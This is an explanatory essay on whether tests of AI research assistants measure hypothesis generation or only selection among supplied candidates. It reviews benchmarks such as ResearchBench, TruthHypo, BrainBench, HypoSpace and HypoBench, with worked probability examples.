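# Measuring whether AI research assistants generate hypotheses or only select among them

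## What generating and selecting a hypothesis mean, and how a test can confuse them

AI research assistants are programs that help with scientific work by searching the literature, analysing data, writing code and proposing hypotheses. Most now run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. A research agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, that carries out many steps of a study without a person directing each one. AI companies want to use these agents in fields including alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI models behave as people intend.

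Programs that search through hypotheses predate language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. King also describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and running the experiments itself. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements that people could inspect. A language model has been trained on much of the published scientific literature, and testers usually give it more material, so it is much harder to tell what the model contributed than it was with Adam.

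### A planet that nobody had seen

A hypothesis is a claim that would explain an observation if it were true, and that further observations could count against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, assuming that only the seven known planets existed. Newton's theory could have been wrong, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently suggested that an eighth planet was disturbing Uranus, and observers found Neptune soon afterwards.

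Adams and Leverrier generated a hypothesis, meaning they produced one that was not in the materials they were given. An examiner could instead hand a student the same observations and a sheet of four possible explanations: Newton's law fails at great distances, the old observations contain errors, a comet struck Uranus, or an unseen planet is pulling on it. A student who ticks the unseen planet is selecting, which means choosing or ranking hypotheses that already exist, whoever wrote them. The list they select from is called a candidate set. Leverrier and the student reach the same correct answer, so an examiner who marks only the final answer cannot tell generation from selection.

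Philosophers have long drawn this distinction but have had trouble keeping to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, nineteenth-century writers came to separate the generation of new knowledge from its assessment, and their successors named the two the context of discovery and the context of justification. Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", placed it on the side of discovery and called it the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In his scheme, we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so we have reason to suspect that A is true. As the same encyclopedia's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who reasons this way already had the idea, and the scheme can at best filter ideas that came from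 somewhere else.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean selecting among hypotheses. In its textbook form, the rule is to infer whichever candidate explanation best explains the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this may only give us the best of a bad lot. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* explains that if every candidate is false, the rule leads to a false conclusion however good we are at comparing them.

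Someone deciding whether to give a machine a new problem, for which nobody has listed the candidate hypotheses, wants to know whether the machine can generate them itself. The origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on its truth, so if we only want to find the planet, it doesn't matter who thought of it.

### How much of the answer comes with the question

Supplied material is everything a test gives a system before it answers. The amount varies, and the sheet of four explanations is an extreme case. *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) worked on the same problem in educational tests for people. It arranged exam questions on a scale from multiple choice to performance, according to how tightly each kind constrains the answer. When 27 test developers sorted 46 questions into the categories, only two disagreed with the intended category for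 the median question. A similar scale works for hypothesis tasks.

| Supplied material | In the Uranus case | What is left for the system to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | "Uranus is not where the theory puts it. Why?" | Finding the relevant facts, choosing a direction, producing a hypothesis, judging it |
| Problem and background | Newton's theory, a catalogue of known planets, earlier papers | Direction, hypothesis and judgement; less if a paper hints at the answer |
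| Problem and data | Decades of recorded positions | Noticing a pattern and producing a hypothesis that explains it |
| Problem and score | A program that reports how closely any suggested explanation reproduces the recorded positions | Thinking of explanations to score; the score does most of the judging |
| Problem and starting direction | "Look for an unseen body beyond Uranus" | The details, such as the body's mass and position |
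| Problem and full candidate set | Four explanations, one of them correct | The choice |

The rows are not strictly ordered, and many tests combine them. A score spares the system the work of selecting a hypothesis but not of generating one, while a candidate set does the reverse. The starting direction, a research approach that people give an agent before it begins, is the easiest to overlook, because the agent's report may well contain a hypothesis that nobody had written down even though a person supplied the important idea. Experiments on automating alignment research have used both scores and starting directions.

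Recent work on machine hypotheses spans the whole table. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) gives the model the background, the research question and several candidate hypotheses, and asks it to recognise the one that experts pursued. This belongs in the bottom row, as do parts of the benchmark ResearchBench. The hypothesis-writing agent in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) works from a dataset summary with sample observations and a description of what a second agent can test, which confines it to hypotheses that the dataset can settle. Even the top row gives the model a starting point that somebody had to find, by noticing that Uranus was in the wrong place. *Before the Action* (2026), which introduces the HypoArena benchmark, points out that discovery outside benchmarks rarely starts from a well-posed question,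 whereas earlier tests typically supplied either structured data or a ready-made question.

How independently a system works is a separate question. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, and wants it reported separately from capability. A system at level 3 chooses and runs its own experiments in a closed loop, but people fix the question and the permitted actions beforehand, so it can work unattended for weeks on an idea that somebody gave it.

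There is evidence that, for people, the format of a test changes what it measures. In *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions*, Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978) gave 172 final-year psychology students two versions of a test called Formulating Hypotheses, one with six free-response items and one with eight machine-scored items. Even after a correction for unreliability, scores from the two versions correlated too weakly for the versions to count as interchangeable, and the correlations were lowest for the number of hypotheses. Quality scores rose with reasoning ability and knowledge in both versions, but only the number of freely written hypotheses was related to divergent production, the psychologists' term for coming up with many different ideas. The researchers judged that the machine-scored version would add little to what the students' graduate admission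 scores already showed. These correlations can't be assumed to hold for language models, but anyone who substitutes a choice test for a free-response test still needs to justify the claim that the two agree.

### Two systems, two rankings

A system can be worse than another at generating good hypotheses but better at selecting them. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* treats each request for a hypothesis as a draw from a distribution over possible hypotheses that the model learned in training. In a made-up example, System A produces a good hypothesis on 2% of its draws, and when its pool of draws contains a good one, it picks a good one 30% of the time. System B produces a good hypothesis on only 0.01% of its draws, but picks a good one 60% of the time when its pool contains one.

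Give both systems a list that contains a good hypothesis, and B wins by 60% to 30%. Now take the list away, let each system make 100 draws, and have it put forward one hypothesis from its own pool. If *g* is the chance of a good hypothesis per draw, *n* the number of draws and *s* the chance of picking well, then

success = [1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ] × *s*

For A, the chance that the pool holds at least one good hypothesis is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and 30% of that is 26%. For B, it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, and 60% of that is 0.6%. A, which did worse than B on the list, now succeeds more than forty times as often.

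The list fixed the term in square brackets at 1, so the test measured only *s*. A score on such a list, however high, gives no information about *g*.

The ranking also depends on the number of draws. A's success rate can't exceed 30%, because A fails to select most of the good hypotheses it generates, while B's limit is 60%. B overtakes A after roughly 6,900 draws if it selects as well from thousands of hypotheses as from a short list, which is doubtful. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that an initial framing may shape everything an agent suggests afterwards. If A's hundred draws are only ten ideas in different words, its success rate falls from 26% to about 5.5%.

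The same paper argues that selection becomes the bottleneck once machines can generate millions of plausible hypotheses, and the example supports this. When B chooses from A's hundred draws, the pair succeeds about 52% of the time, twice as often as A alone. Selection is therefore well worth measuring, but it adds this much only because A generated the hypotheses that B chooses from.

### Is invention itself a kind of selection?

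A critic may say that generating and selecting a hypothesis differ only in degree. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention". People produce variations without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. *Without Miracles* quotes him calling this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". On this view, Leverrier also ran through candidates and dropped the bad ones, but in his head. The objection is more pressing for language models. A model writes each word by choosing among many possible next words, and an agent may draft fifty hypotheses in its working notes before showing one, so it is unclear where generating stops.

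Much of the dispute over Campbell concerns the word "blind". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three possible meanings. Variation could be random, with every idea equally likely. It could be undirected, so that whatever decides which ideas survive has no influence on which ideas occur. Or it could be merely unjustified, meaning that we do not know in advance whether an idea is worth anything. Critics of Campbell reply that scientists' ideas are guided, since useful ideas are more likely to occur to people who are thinking about the problem. Kronfeldner sides with them against the Darwinian reading, but finds that both camps largely accept the same facts and disagree about how to describe them. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defends Campbell and agrees that an idea can be partly guided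 and partly blind. In these terms, both imaginary systems vary and select, and the gap between 2% and 0.01% measures how much better guided A's variations are.

The objection may be right as a claim about minds, but it matters little for the measurement. A tester can record which hypotheses were in the supplied material and which appeared first in the system's output without knowing what went on inside the system. An agent that drafts fifty hypotheses and puts forward one has both generated and selected. If a researcher reads the fifty and finds the good one, the tester should record that the researcher did the selecting. King asks for this kind of record, which separates human from machine contributions to each scientific claim.

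Simonton's own theory gives a further reason to keep the two apart. He scores the creativity of an idea, for the person who has it, as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

where *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, *u* is how useful it proves, and *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1, and because the terms multiply, an idea that is obvious or useless scores nothing. Simonton then contrasts two kinds of search. James Watson, fitting together models of the four DNA bases, knew that one of four combinations had to work, so *v* was about ¼ for each. A fossil hunter at an unexplored site has no assurance that there is anything to find, and *v* is 0. A candidate set with a guaranteed right answer puts the system in Watson's position. It also prints the idea on the page, which brings *p* close to 1, and the formula then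 gives almost no credit for ticking it, however useful the idea is.

Hints make it harder to tell whether an agent generated a hypothesis. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British philosopher Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks we should call that imaginative unless an adult had been steering the conversation and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. Boden does not say how many ideas the adult can mention before the answer changes, and there is probably no general answer. A starting direction given to an agent is a hint of this kind. Reporting the hint alongside the result is more useful than deciding whether the agent "really" had the idea.

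### New to the model, new to the record

The girl's remark was new to her, but the idea was about four centuries old. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody had it before. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden observes that historians care about historical creativity, while the interesting question for psychologists is how anyone could come up with something they had never thought of.

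Machine hypotheses can be new in the same two senses. A hypothesis is new to the model if it is absent from the system's training data and inputs, even if someone has published it. It is new to the record if it is absent from everything published before the system produced it. A model that reaches a result in a paper it never saw has shown that it can generate hypotheses, but it has not given science a new one. Boden treats historical creativity as a special case of psychological creativity, but a model's hypothesis can be new to the record without being new to the model. Suppose a biologist types an unpublished hunch into a chat window and the model returns it in better prose. Someone who checked only the literature would count the hypothesis as novel, even though the model got it from the biologist.

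Most tests of generation have the opposite problem, contamination, which means that the test's answer is in the model's training data. Contamination can make the task in the table's top row easier than the one in the bottom row. If a current language model is asked why Uranus strayed from its predicted path, with no list and no hints, it will name Neptune, because its training data includes many books that tell the story. Contamination also affects choice tests, since a model may recognise the published hypothesis among its rivals without weighing any of them.

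The test's own documents can also reveal the answer. *Before the Action* notes that a model given a paper that reports a finding need only restate the finding. HypoArena therefore reconstructs the situation before anyone had drawn the conclusion, and withholds the hypotheses and their evidence for checking. This keeps the answer out of the inputs, but the model may still have learned it in training. To rule that out, testers have to use findings published after the training data was collected, or problems whose answers have never been published.

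## Tests that hand the model a list of candidates

Testing a model on findings too recent to be in its training data avoids contamination, but its answers are still hard to grade. The model may word the right hypothesis in an unfamiliar way, or suggest a good one that the scientists never tried. Giving the model a list of candidates removes this difficulty, because a program can check its choice against the published answer. Several prominent tests of machine hypotheses rely wholly or partly on such lists.

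### How ResearchBench takes a paper apart

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,386 papers in twelve disciplines, from cell biology to law, all published in 2024 or later. A language model splits each paper into a research question, a survey of the background, a hypothesis, and the "inspirations", the outside knowledge that the scientists combined with the background to reach the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The question was how to adjust a many-layered model automatically from data, the inspiration was the chain rule of calculus, and the hypothesis was backpropagation.

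Each inspiration in the benchmark is the title and abstract of a paper that the original paper cites. The program checks that every inspiration is necessary and that the inspirations together cover the hypothesis, and it searches again if either check fails. Five doctoral students compared 62 of these decompositions with the full papers and found major errors in five and minor errors in six more.

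The first task is inspiration retrieval. The model receives the research question and 75 papers, of which two or three are true inspirations. The others are decoys: 25 cited by the original paper or similar to it in title, 25 from elsewhere in its discipline, and 25 from unrelated disciplines. The model goes through the papers in five groups of 15, keeps three from each, and then picks three of the remaining 15. In one example, the question was how to make a cheap material that removes the dye methylene blue from water. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly picked a paper on charcoal-supported iron and, less predictably, one on growing silver nanowires.

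For the second task, hypothesis composition, the model receives the true inspirations and must combine them with the background to form a hypothesis. A language model marks the result from 0 to 5 by how many key points of the published hypothesis it covers. This counts as generation because the model isn't given the hypothesis itself, though it is given the main ingredients. The marks measure only agreement with the published paper. In one example, the researchers had attached a breast cancer drug to carbon dots and coated the dots with exosomes, tiny sacs that cancer cells release. GPT-4o also attached the drug to carbon dots, but put them in a gel that responds to the acidity of tumours. It scored 2 out of 5, regardless of whether the gel might work.

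In the third task, hypothesis ranking, the model compares the published hypothesis with each of 15 machine-written alternatives. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Ten of the alternatives are based on an incomplete set of the true inspirations, and five are based on decoys.

| Task | What the model receives | Guessing | GPT-4o | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
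| Retrieval | Question and 75 papers, true inspirations included | 4% | 45.7% of true inspirations in the final three | GPT-4o |
| Composition | Question, background and the true inspirations | – | 53.4% of the maximum mark | Qwen Plus, 57.5% |
| Ranking | Question and two hypotheses, one of them published | 50% | 59.6% of comparisons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 81.6% |

All twelve models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. Contamination probably explains little of them, because GPT-4o's retrieval score fell only from 45.7% to 45.2% when Liu and colleagues limited the test to papers published after July 2024.

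The retrieval score is inflated because many of the decoys are easy to reject. GPT-4o kept 55% of the nearest decoys in the first round but only 2% of those from unrelated disciplines. A program that discarded the 50 more distant decoys and picked three of the remaining papers at random would still find about 11% of the true inspirations. GPT-4o found about four times as many, which is still impressive, but less so than its elevenfold advantage over random guessing from the full list.

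In the ranking task, many models' answers depended on the order of the two hypotheses. When the order changed, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 61.5% of pairs, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B did so on 91.7%.

### Does solving the three tasks solve discovery?

Liu and colleagues make a strong claim for their three tasks, that "perfectly solving these sub-tasks perfectly solves the overall discovery task". In a 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues had called the set only "near-sufficient". The argument assumes that most hypotheses combine a background *b* with a few inspirations *i*₁ to *i*ₖ. The probability of reaching hypothesis *h* is then roughly a product over the inspirations, added one at a time:

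P(*h* | *b*) ≈ ∏ P(*i*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *I*) × P(*h*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *i*ⱼ)

The first factor is the chance of finding the next inspiration in *I*, and the second is the chance of working it correctly into the hypothesis so far. Ranking then picks the best of the finished hypotheses.

If we grant the assumption, the claim about perfect solutions follows. But *I* in the formula stands for the entire scientific literature, whereas in the test it stands for 75 papers that are certain to include the right ones. A perfect retrieval score would show that a model can recognise an inspiration when it is already on a short list. The three tasks also don't test whether a model can find the question in the first place.

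Models' errors compound across steps. Suppose a paper has two inspirations and GPT-4o keeps each with a probability of 45.7%, independently of the other. It then keeps both about 21% of the time. If, for illustration, we treat its composition score of 53.4% as the probability that it then writes the right hypothesis, the whole chain succeeds about 11% of the time, even with perfect ranking.

Each selection round keeps a fifth of the papers, so a pool of about 1.2 million would need six more rounds than a pool of 75. If a true inspiration survives each extra round as often as it survived GPT-4o's first one (83.4%), it reaches the final three about 15% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 1% of the time. This estimate is crude because a larger pool contains more obviously irrelevant papers but also more near misses.

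Running a model many times may not make up for a 1% success rate, because the attempts would not be independent. Liu and colleagues describe language models as "research hypothesis mines", in which more computing power means more miners, and three hundred independent attempts at 1% each would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But in a sample of retrieval errors by GPT-4o and other models, Liu and colleagues attributed 56% to judging relevance by overlapping words in the title or abstract, and 23% to missing useful papers from other disciplines that used different terms. A model that makes these errors will tend to miss the same inspiration on every attempt.

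The supplied background can also contain part of the answer, because the program extracts the background from the finished paper. In one worked example, the published hypothesis attributes a film's absorption of terahertz radiation to two mechanisms, guided mode resonance and localized surface plasmon resonance. The background survey for the same paper lists both as the key mechanisms of absorption, so anyone who reads it has half of the explanation before starting work.

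### One published hypothesis among sixteen

In August 2026, *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* reported a different use of ResearchBench's hypotheses, with eight models, three of them newer than any that Liu and colleagues had tested. For each of 1,323 papers, the task was to pick the published hypothesis from all 16 candidates. The researchers gave GPT-5 the whole list and asked for its top five in order. With seven smaller models they asked for no judgement at all. They fed each model the background, the question and a single candidate, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The score of a hypothesis *h* with *T* tokens is its average surprise:

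*S*(*h*) = −(1/*T*) ∑ log *p*(*w*ₜ | background, question, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

The candidate with the lowest score is ranked first. By this method, the seven models ranked the published hypothesis first for 33.1% of papers on average, compared with 6.25% for guessing. GPT-5 ranked it first for 16.6%. A second version of the score, which uses the model's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities, did about as well on average (32.8%). Its best result was 53.1%, from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, but this was the highest of 14 combinations and the researchers selected it after seeing the results.

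One figure in the study understates GPT-5's performance. When the published hypothesis was compared with each rival, GPT-5 appeared to prefer it only 37.4% of the time, which is below chance. But GPT-5 had named only five candidates, and the researchers ranked the published hypothesis last whenever it was not among them. If we instead assume that the missing hypothesis would have beaten half of the other unnamed candidates, the figure rises to about 57%, which is still poor for a model so much larger than the others.

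There is good reason to suspect that the style of the hypotheses gives the answer away. Llama 3.2 1B was by far the worst model at ResearchBench's retrieval task, where it found 11.9% of the true inspirations. It is unlikely to be the best judge of which hypothesis is scientifically sound, and more likely to be responding to the wording. The researchers acknowledge that experts' hypotheses may be more fluent than the decoys, and that their design cannot separate fluency from plausibility.

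Expert prose may not be the main clue, since in ResearchBench a language model extracts the hypothesis from the paper. A likelier clue is that the extracted text describes research that somebody has finished. In ResearchBench's own example of a ranking question, about black holes and their host galaxies, the published hypothesis cites as evidence the detection of an unusually small black hole in a distant quasar. Its rival announces what "we will quantify" with telescope data. A reader who knows nothing about black holes could guess which of these came from a completed study. (GPT-4o guessed wrong.)

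Memorisation is a less convincing explanation. The two small Llama models had the best results, and their training data ends in December 2023, before the papers came out. A simple check on style would be to score the 16 candidates again without the background and the question. If the published hypothesis still came first about as often, the scores would depend little on the science.

### A three-way choice under the name of generation

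Some tests present a choice among listed answers as hypothesis generation. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced TruthHypo, a set of 2,024 biomedical questions about relations that did not appear in the literature before 2024. The prompt describes the model as a scientist whose task is to generate a hypothesis, then names two entities and lists three permitted answers. For a chemical and a gene, the answers are a positive correlation, a negative correlation and no relation.

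TruthHypo's main test measures selection. From all the chemicals and genes in biology, someone has already picked two that might be connected, and the model only has to label the pair. Because some labels are more common than others, always giving the most common label for each type of pair would score 41%. GPT-4o scored 61.8% from its training alone and 67.0% with help from the literature and a database of known relations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.2% unaided, barely above the 41% baseline.

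Xiong and colleagues also ran a small study with free-form hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini wrote five for each background, and a program called KnowHD scored each hypothesis by the share of its underlying claims that existing knowledge supports. The researchers then formed 54 pairs, each with one well-supported and one poorly supported hypothesis. Two experts judged which hypothesis in each pair was more likely to be true, and they chose the well-supported one 59% of the time. Although GPT-4o-mini generated the hypotheses, the experiment tested how well KnowHD selects among them. It shows that KnowHD is modestly useful for this, but not how good GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses were compared with anyone else's.

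### Fixed questions and whole projects

The format of these tests would matter less if good answers to fixed questions reliably led to good research. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) directly examines whether they do. Its benchmark, SDE, has 1,125 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, grouped into 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. SDE also has eight projects in which a model suggests hypotheses, a simulator or other program evaluates them, and the better ones advance to the next round.

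Results on questions and on projects often agree. Models that answered questions about gene manipulation and algebra well also did well at gene editing and at finding equations to fit data. In chemistry, though, models that did better on one kind of test sometimes did worse on the other. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it). But when the project required complete multi-step routes, the models often wrote invalid molecules or reactions, and none outperformed traditional retrosynthesis programs. The best language model on the project was GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and has no extended reasoning.

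The reverse happened with transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. No model was good at questions about their properties, such as oxidation and spin states. Yet within 100 suggestions, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the complex, among 1.37 million, whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can make up for gaps in its detailed knowledge if it has a sense of which direction to search in.

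In these projects, the researchers gave the model more than a bare problem: they defined the space of possible hypotheses and provided a score after every round. The metal complexes amount to a list of candidates too long for anyone to read. Even so, the gap undermines the use of question scores as a stand-in for research ability. If fixed questions can mislead about a search with a defined space and constant feedback, they are a weak guide to research without them.

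Newer tests have started to score multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does this for 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its open-ended questions still have a reference answer, so they test whether a model can reach a known result without being shown options.

### Predicting which result or idea will win

Choice tests can also require a prediction of which of two outcomes an experiment will produce. An early example was BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Participants choose between an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and a version with altered results, for instance with "decreases" changed to "increases". Language models beat human experts by a substantial margin. They chose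 the version whose text was less surprising, much as the models in the 16-candidate study did.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models' lead over people on BrainBench was smaller on the cases that GPT-4 wrote than on those that neuroscientists wrote. This is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion that the models were merely spotting the edits, some of which GPT-4 had made. But success on BrainBench doesn't require anything like a scientist's reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did at least as well as models trained on it in the normal order. Both could apparently learn which findings tend to go with which methods, which is enough to choose between two finished abstracts.

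Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench too easy because its two abstracts differ only in their results, so in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* they set a harder task in AI research. A model reads a research goal and descriptions of two competing methods, with all results removed, and predicts which method performs better on most of a set of standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 past pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, after which it predicted 77% of 1,585 test pairs correctly. At least one method in each test pair was too recent for GPT-4.1's original training data.

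Without the extra training, the same model with the same search tool scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is debatable because they counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner in both orders. Under that rule, a model choosing at random each time would score 25%, while one with consistent but uninformed preferences would score 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%. The 52% score could therefore reflect some knowledge or only consistent preferences.

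The comparison with people is suggestive but small. On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system.

The most relevant result for new ideas comes from 33 comparisons involving unpublished methods, about half of them written by a language model. The system predicted 21 correctly, or 63.6%. The ideas had never been online, so contamination is impossible, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

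Wen and colleagues tested whether their system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions did not mislead the system, and it did not simply favour newer methods. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% of the time when it had less. These features therefore affect its predictions but do not explain most of its success.

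Mule and colleagues got a similar result from a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After training on past comparisons, it scored 77.1% on their test, against 61.1% for GPT-5. A version trained to give reasons scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. But on recent comparisons from outside language research, the trained versions scored below 50%, about the same as GPT-5. One of them sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

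Outside AI research, models seem less reliable at predicting results. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 tasks on the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some leading models did better than people, but their accuracy was only about 20% whether their confidence was high or low. A laboratory using such a model to choose experiments could not rely on the model's confidence to decide which predictions to trust.

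### From choosing a hypothesis to writing one

If a group has a hundred ideas and can test only five, a model with the accuracy that Wen and colleagues report could save it months, regardless of who came up with the ideas. Mule and colleagues' small model also shows that people can train the skill of selection on its own, so the hypothetical System B, which selects well and generates badly, is realistic.

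Even the word-probability method, which comes closest to measuring generation, would not expose such a system. The probability a model assigns to a hypothesis after reading the question is also the probability that it would write exactly those words if it continued the text. Suppose the published hypothesis is 60 tokens long with an average surprise of 2.0 nats per token, and each of its 15 rivals averages 2.1. The published hypothesis ranks first, so the model gets full marks, but the chance that the model would write it word for word is *e*⁻¹²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵².

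The same idea can be worded in many other ways, and the chance of generating it is the sum of the chances of all its wordings. That sum might be 2% or 0.01%, as with the two systems in the earlier example, and the ranking would be the same. To estimate it, testers have to remove the list, ask for hypotheses many times, and count how often a good one appears. They then return to the original problem of marking free answers, which is easier if they have built the world that the hypotheses are about.

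## Tests that ask for hypotheses from constructed evidence

To ask the Uranus question without contamination, an examiner could invent a solar system, calculate how its planets would move, and leave one out of the catalogue. A program with a record of the missing planet can then check the model's explanation. Researchers have built several kinds of artificial world on this principle. The drawback is that the designer decides what the world contains, and therefore which hypotheses can be right.

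### Every explanation that fits

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, built worlds small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the observations. In one, the model sees a grid from above and must say how many blocks stand on each occupied square. In another, it learns which parts of a network respond when something disturbs one part, and must work out the wiring. A third gives the traits of parents and offspring and asks for a logical formula that connects them. The observations usually leave many answers open, and the model's task is to find them all. In most of the experiments it makes as many suggestions as there are hypotheses that fit. Three fractions describe the result:

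- validity = suggestions that fit the observations ÷ all suggestions
- uniqueness = suggestions that differ from every earlier one ÷ all suggestions
- recovery = different suggestions that fit ÷ all hypotheses that fit

Suppose two squares are occupied, a stack can be up to three blocks high, and blocks can't float. Each stack has three possible heights, so nine arrangements fit. A model makes nine suggestions. Four times it puts one block on each square, three times it puts three on each, and once it puts one block on the first square and two on the second. Its last suggestion has a floating block. Eight suggestions fit, so validity is 89%. Only four are distinct, so uniqueness is 44%. The model has found three of the nine arrangements that fit, so recovery is 33%. It would very likely have received full marks on a test that asked for a single explanation.

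When 27 block arrangements fitted the evidence, the strongest models in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4) each recovered at least 95% of them. With 125 block arrangements or 160 wirings, every suggestion they made was still valid, but they recovered only 58% to 79% of the possibilities. The formulas were harder still. On the most difficult set, ranking by validity alone would put GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 (68% against 65%), even though GPT-5 recovered 48% of the formulas and GPT-4o recovered 14%.

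Chen and colleagues explain the low recovery by treating each suggestion as a draw from a distribution, as in the earlier example of Systems A and B. If *M* hypotheses fit and the model suggests hypothesis *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each of *n* draws, then

expected recovery = (1/*M*) ∑ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

When a few hypotheses have most of the probability, the others rarely appear. For example, if 160 hypotheses fit the evidence and 20 of them share 99% of the probability, 160 draws will produce at most 22 different hypotheses on average, and 1,600 draws will produce at most 36.

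This can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that the draws are independent. A model that gave 27 arrangements equal probability would recover only about 64% of them in 27 independent draws, since some would come up more than once. The leading models did far better. In the formal description of the tasks, the model receives its earlier suggestions before it makes the next one. So the models in the larger worlds apparently repeated themselves even though they had received their previous answers, which is a more serious failing than bad luck in sampling.

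More attempts did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues allowed three times as many suggestions on the hardest formulas, Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by about two points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by ten. The models also favoured simple answers. In one comparison, none of the seven recovered any valid formulas above a modest level of complexity. Asking for one level of complexity at a time raised Grok-4's recovery of these formulas from zero to 17%, but GPT-5 gained only three points on them and its overall recovery fell. The researchers had also divided the requests according to the number of valid formulas at each level, which nobody would know for an unsolved problem.

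One small case used real measurements of how yeast cells fared when one or two of six genes were missing. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every formula that fitted the data, while every suggestion from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o contradicted it.

### Rules hidden in prose

A block puzzle states its observations in the same terms as the answer, but scientists often have to decide first which features of a messy observation matter. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in a test with 194 datasets in twelve domains. Seven domains are real, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and nobody knows their true hypotheses. For the other five, which are invented, the researchers choose some features and a rule that links them to an outcome, then usually have a language model write texts that express the features. In the college admissions domain, for example, the rule might admit students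 who have an A in maths and at least one publication. The tested model reads about applicants and whether they got in, then tries to work out the rule.

The score, called the hypothesis discovery rate, multiplies the share of true features the model finds by its average accuracy in describing their effects. GPT-4o grades each description from 0 to 1. A model that found three of four features and averaged 0.8 on their effects would score 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

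The best model in the easiest worlds, which had one relevant feature and no noise, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 93.8%. With more deeply nested rules it was still the best, but it scored only 38.8%. It did about as badly when some outcomes were wrong (40.0%) or the texts contained many irrelevant features (38.3%). Two of the other models, however, did better on rules that combined two conditions than on rules with only one.

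All these scores come from a procedure that keeps a bank of hypotheses, tests them on examples, and writes new ones when the old ones fail. The model therefore had a running score for its hypotheses as well as the data, and the procedure did much of the selecting.

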